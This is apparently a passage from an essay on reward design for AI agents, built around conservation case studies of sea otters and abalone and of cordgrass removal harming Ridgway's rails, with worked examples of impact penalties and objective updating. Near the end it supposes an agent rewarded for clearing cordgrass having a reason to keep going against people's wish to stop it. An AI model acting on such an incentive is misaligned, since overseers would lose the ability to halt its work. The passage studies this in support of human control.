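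Chadès and colleagues tried two reward schemes based on official risk categories. The joint scheme gave a reward only when both species were at "special concern" or better, and gave the largest reward when both were "not at risk". The looser scheme also gave a reward when only one species was doing well. Nobody had measured how otter predation varies with the numbers of each species, so the team tried three possibilities. The table shows the results for the joint scheme, where the score is the expected total reward over 50 years.

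| Assumed predation on abalone | Best plan without removing otters | Score | Score if the agent can also remove otters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with abalone density only | Reintroduce otters at once, then enforce the ban | 66 | 66 |
| Rises with otter numbers only | Enforce the ban for 10–15 years, then reintroduce otters | 20 | 25 |
| Depends on both and levels off | Reintroduce otters at once, then enforce the ban | 54 | 85 |

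No plan kept both species "not at risk". In the best results, otters were "not at risk" and abalone were at "special concern". Chadès and colleagues suggest that their assumptions may be unrealistic, or that the official target for abalone may be unachievable wherever otters live.

Including both species in the reward made the conflict visible, but it didn't settle what managers should do first. The right first step depended on how otters hunt, just as the right order of removal on Santa Cruz Island depended on what the eagles would eat next. An agent with the wrong assumption about how otters hunt could bring them back 10 or 15 years too early, even if its reward included the abalone.

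The reward also stays the same when a population changes within a category. Abalone could fall 39%, from 0.49 to 0.30 per square metre, and still be classed as "special concern".

A follow-up, *Setting realistic recovery targets for two interacting endangered species* (2012), again found the two recovery targets hard to meet together. Otters recovered in the simulations, but abalone missed their target even when the agent reduced predation and poaching. With otters present, poaching had to fall by at least half to meet even the short-term goals for abalone. Removing otters helped only marginally, and only if predation was strong, so removal looks less useful than it did in the best case in 2007.

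*Evaluating potential conservation conflicts between two listed species* (2015) compared 12 sites in California and found more black abalone where there were more otters. An agent that assumed more otters must mean fewer abalone would have expected the opposite. Abalone at the sites with more otters also lived in better-hidden places, which may protect them from poachers. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns a different species of abalone.

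Researchers still use the otter and abalone model. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* combines the two species' densities with a rule that gives more weight to whichever is lower. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, densities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.26, while 0.5 and 0.4 score 0.42, although the first pair has the higher average. In tests with preferences the agents had not been trained on, this rule produced more balanced populations than an existing method. The rule can stop an agent from sacrificing one listed species for another, but it doesn't protect unlisted species, and equal densities of a predator and its prey have no special ecological meaning.

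### Cordgrass and rails in San Francisco Bay

Managers in San Francisco Bay discovered how much a second species mattered only after they had started work. The California Ridgway's rail is an endangered marsh bird that now lives only around the bay. In the 1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers planted Atlantic cordgrass there. It crossed with the native cordgrass, and the hybrid, which grows taller and denser than either parent, spread over marshes and mudflats. The hybrid threatened native plants and the feeding grounds of more than 30 species of shorebird, but it gave the rails somewhere to nest and hide at high tide.

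Crews began large-scale removal of the hybrid in 2005, mainly with herbicide, and had cleared more than 95% of it by 2012. Casazza, Overton and colleagues (2016) combined the rail counts from those years in *Endangered species management and ecosystem restoration* and estimated that the population fell by 9% a year, or nearly half in total. In marshes the hybrid had never invaded, the decline was about 3% a year, too small to distinguish from no change. In invaded marshes, the annual decline was one percentage point steeper for each additional 2.5% of the surface that crews cleared.

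At Colma Marsh, the hybrid shrank from 20.6 hectares to almost nothing, and the rail count fell from 63 to zero. Most of the birds had not moved elsewhere. Of 108 rails that researchers fitted with radio transmitters, only four left for another marsh.

The managers had known that rails used the hybrid, but they lacked the data to predict the effects of removing it, and no one had estimated how much damage it would do if left alone. Casazza and colleagues, who include people from the removal project, say that removal outpaced monitoring and had no agreed stopping threshold. In 2011, after a review under the Endangered Species Act, regulators barred treatment in 26 marshes, which held more than half of the remaining invaded habitat.

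Lampert, Hastings and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal approaches for balancing invasive species eradication and endangered species management*, calculated what managers should do if they valued both goals. Considering each task separately, managers should remove the hybrid and restore the native cordgrass as fast as possible. With both goals in the objective, the best plan was to remove the hybrid less intensively over a longer period, so that native plants had time to replace the cover. Replanting takes time partly because the two kinds of cordgrass look alike, so crews had to wait at least three years after confirming that the hybrid was gone before they could plant the native one.

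Managers later adopted a phased approach at the restricted sites. The Invasive Spartina Project (2024), which runs the removal, reported reductions of at least 97% at eight of the nine sites for which it gave figures. According to Golden Gate Bird Alliance's *The Invasive Spartina Project and Rails*, the hybrid covered 18 net acres in 2025, down from 805 in 2005, and the project had put in more than 650,000 native plants.

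The Invasive Spartina Project's *Spring 2026 Update* (2026) reports 715 rails, up from 633 at the same sites a year earlier. The increase is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that phasing caused it. Rails have also spread into former salt ponds that managers reopened to the tides, and there is no comparable bay where fast removal continued.

China is removing the same Atlantic cordgrass from its coast to restore bare mudflats, without replanting native vegetation. *The First Record of the Slaty‐Breasted Rail Lewinia striata* reports that wading birds have increased where the cordgrass has gone. The effect on native birds that have come to depend on the cordgrass is still unclear.

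### What a reward for rails adds to a penalty

An example worked by hand shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a marsh has ten sections and an agent earns 1 point for each one it clears. The number of rails is proportional to the number of sections with cover, and the rails die out if no section has cover. The agent can replant a cleared section, but the section takes six years to provide cover again.

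Suppose the AUP penalty uses a single auxiliary reward for rails, the stepwise inaction baseline and a discount of 0.99 per year. Each of the first nine clearings then has a penalty of only 0.006, because the agent could replant. Clearing the last section before any cover has grown back has a penalty of 0.95. For any $\beta$ between about 1.1 and 170, the agent clears nine sections and then either stops or replants one of them so that it can clear the tenth. It has no reason to replant the others, so the rails end up at a tenth of their original number in both cases.

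Suppose the designer drops the penalty and gives the agent 1 point a year for a full population of rails, and proportionally less for a smaller one. Clearing and replanting a section earns 1 point and loses about 0.6 while the cover regrows. The agent therefore clears the marsh and, if the replanting itself loses few enough points, replants all of it. Unlike the penalty, a reward for rails gives the agent a reason to repair what it has damaged.

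But it doesn't give the agent a reason to go slowly. The agent would clear nine sections at once and leave the rails at a tenth of their usual number for six years, because in this model a small population is as safe as a large one. A designer could add the risk that a small population dies out by chance, or limit how far the rails may fall. The San Francisco project has such a limit. The Invasive Spartina Project's *Fall 2025 Update* (2025) explains that the annual surveys check whether the work is affecting rails more than its permits allow.

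Putting species in the reward also means deciding how much weight to give each one. *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (2026) trains an agent to manage a fatal deer disease by changing the hunting rate, decontaminating the environment, or both. Different reward weights led to qualitatively different strategies. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* trains models with various weights on carbon storage and extinction risk, so that people can see the trade-offs before choosing. Comparing weights this way is practical with two objectives but much harder with fifty.

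A general penalty is most useful for species that are in the agent's model but that nobody has thought about enough to value. If a model has 100 species and people have set weights for five, a penalty can cover the other 95 without anyone having to rank them, but it will also discourage welcome changes to them. Neither approach helps with species missing from the model, like the rats on Christmas Island.

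### Using both, in stages

A designer could combine the two approaches by rewarding the agent for the species people know they care about and applying a penalty with a modest weight to everything else in the model. The penalty should leave out the rewarded species so that it doesn't count their recovery against the agent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a similar combination. In their version, people regularly inspect the world and give the agent a new list. They choose attributes by *sensitivity*, the utility gained for each unit of the limited resource:

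$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

If the list contains the most sensitive attributes, the agent is certain to improve matters as long as it changes the world only a little between updates. The regulators in San Francisco Bay did something similar in 2011, when they gave the rails higher priority because their counts were falling. If the agent can also keep every unlisted attribute constant, and each list contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

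The guarantee for updates alone requires that the agent lower an unlisted attribute only to raise a listed one. Without this condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately. A cascade like the one on Macquarie Island breaks the condition, because the lost vegetation did nothing for the petrels. Holding everything else constant would prevent the cascade, but no manager can do that in an ecosystem that changes by itself. The theorems are therefore a good argument for going slowly and revising the objective, but they don't guarantee that this will work.

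How slowly managers should clear the hybrid depends on how soon a problem would show up in the rail counts. Suppose the counts vary by 15% from year to year for reasons unrelated to the work. The difference between two counts then varies by about 21%, so a 9% decline in one year would be impossible to detect. After five years at that rate, the population would be down by 38%, which would be hard to miss. But if managers cleared one of ten sections every five years, they would need 45 years to reach the last one, and the remaining hybrid would keep spreading seed to the cleared marshes. Earlier signs, such as nest counts or the survival of marked birds, could allow shorter gaps between clearings.

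Casazza and colleagues recommend that managers agree in advance on the thresholds at which they would change course, and that they treat inaction as an intervention with its own risks. If an AI agent did the work, people would need to set those thresholds and keep the power to stop the work, since an agent rewarded for clearing cordgrass has a reason to continue.

Monitoring can also cover species that aren't in the objective. Olofson Environmental's *2025 California Ridgway's Rail Surveys* (2026) describes counts the project needs to plan its work and obtain permits. While listening for Ridgway's rails, the surveyors also record three other species, including the threatened California black rail. This takes little extra effort and could reveal a decline that nobody had thought to include in a model or a reward.
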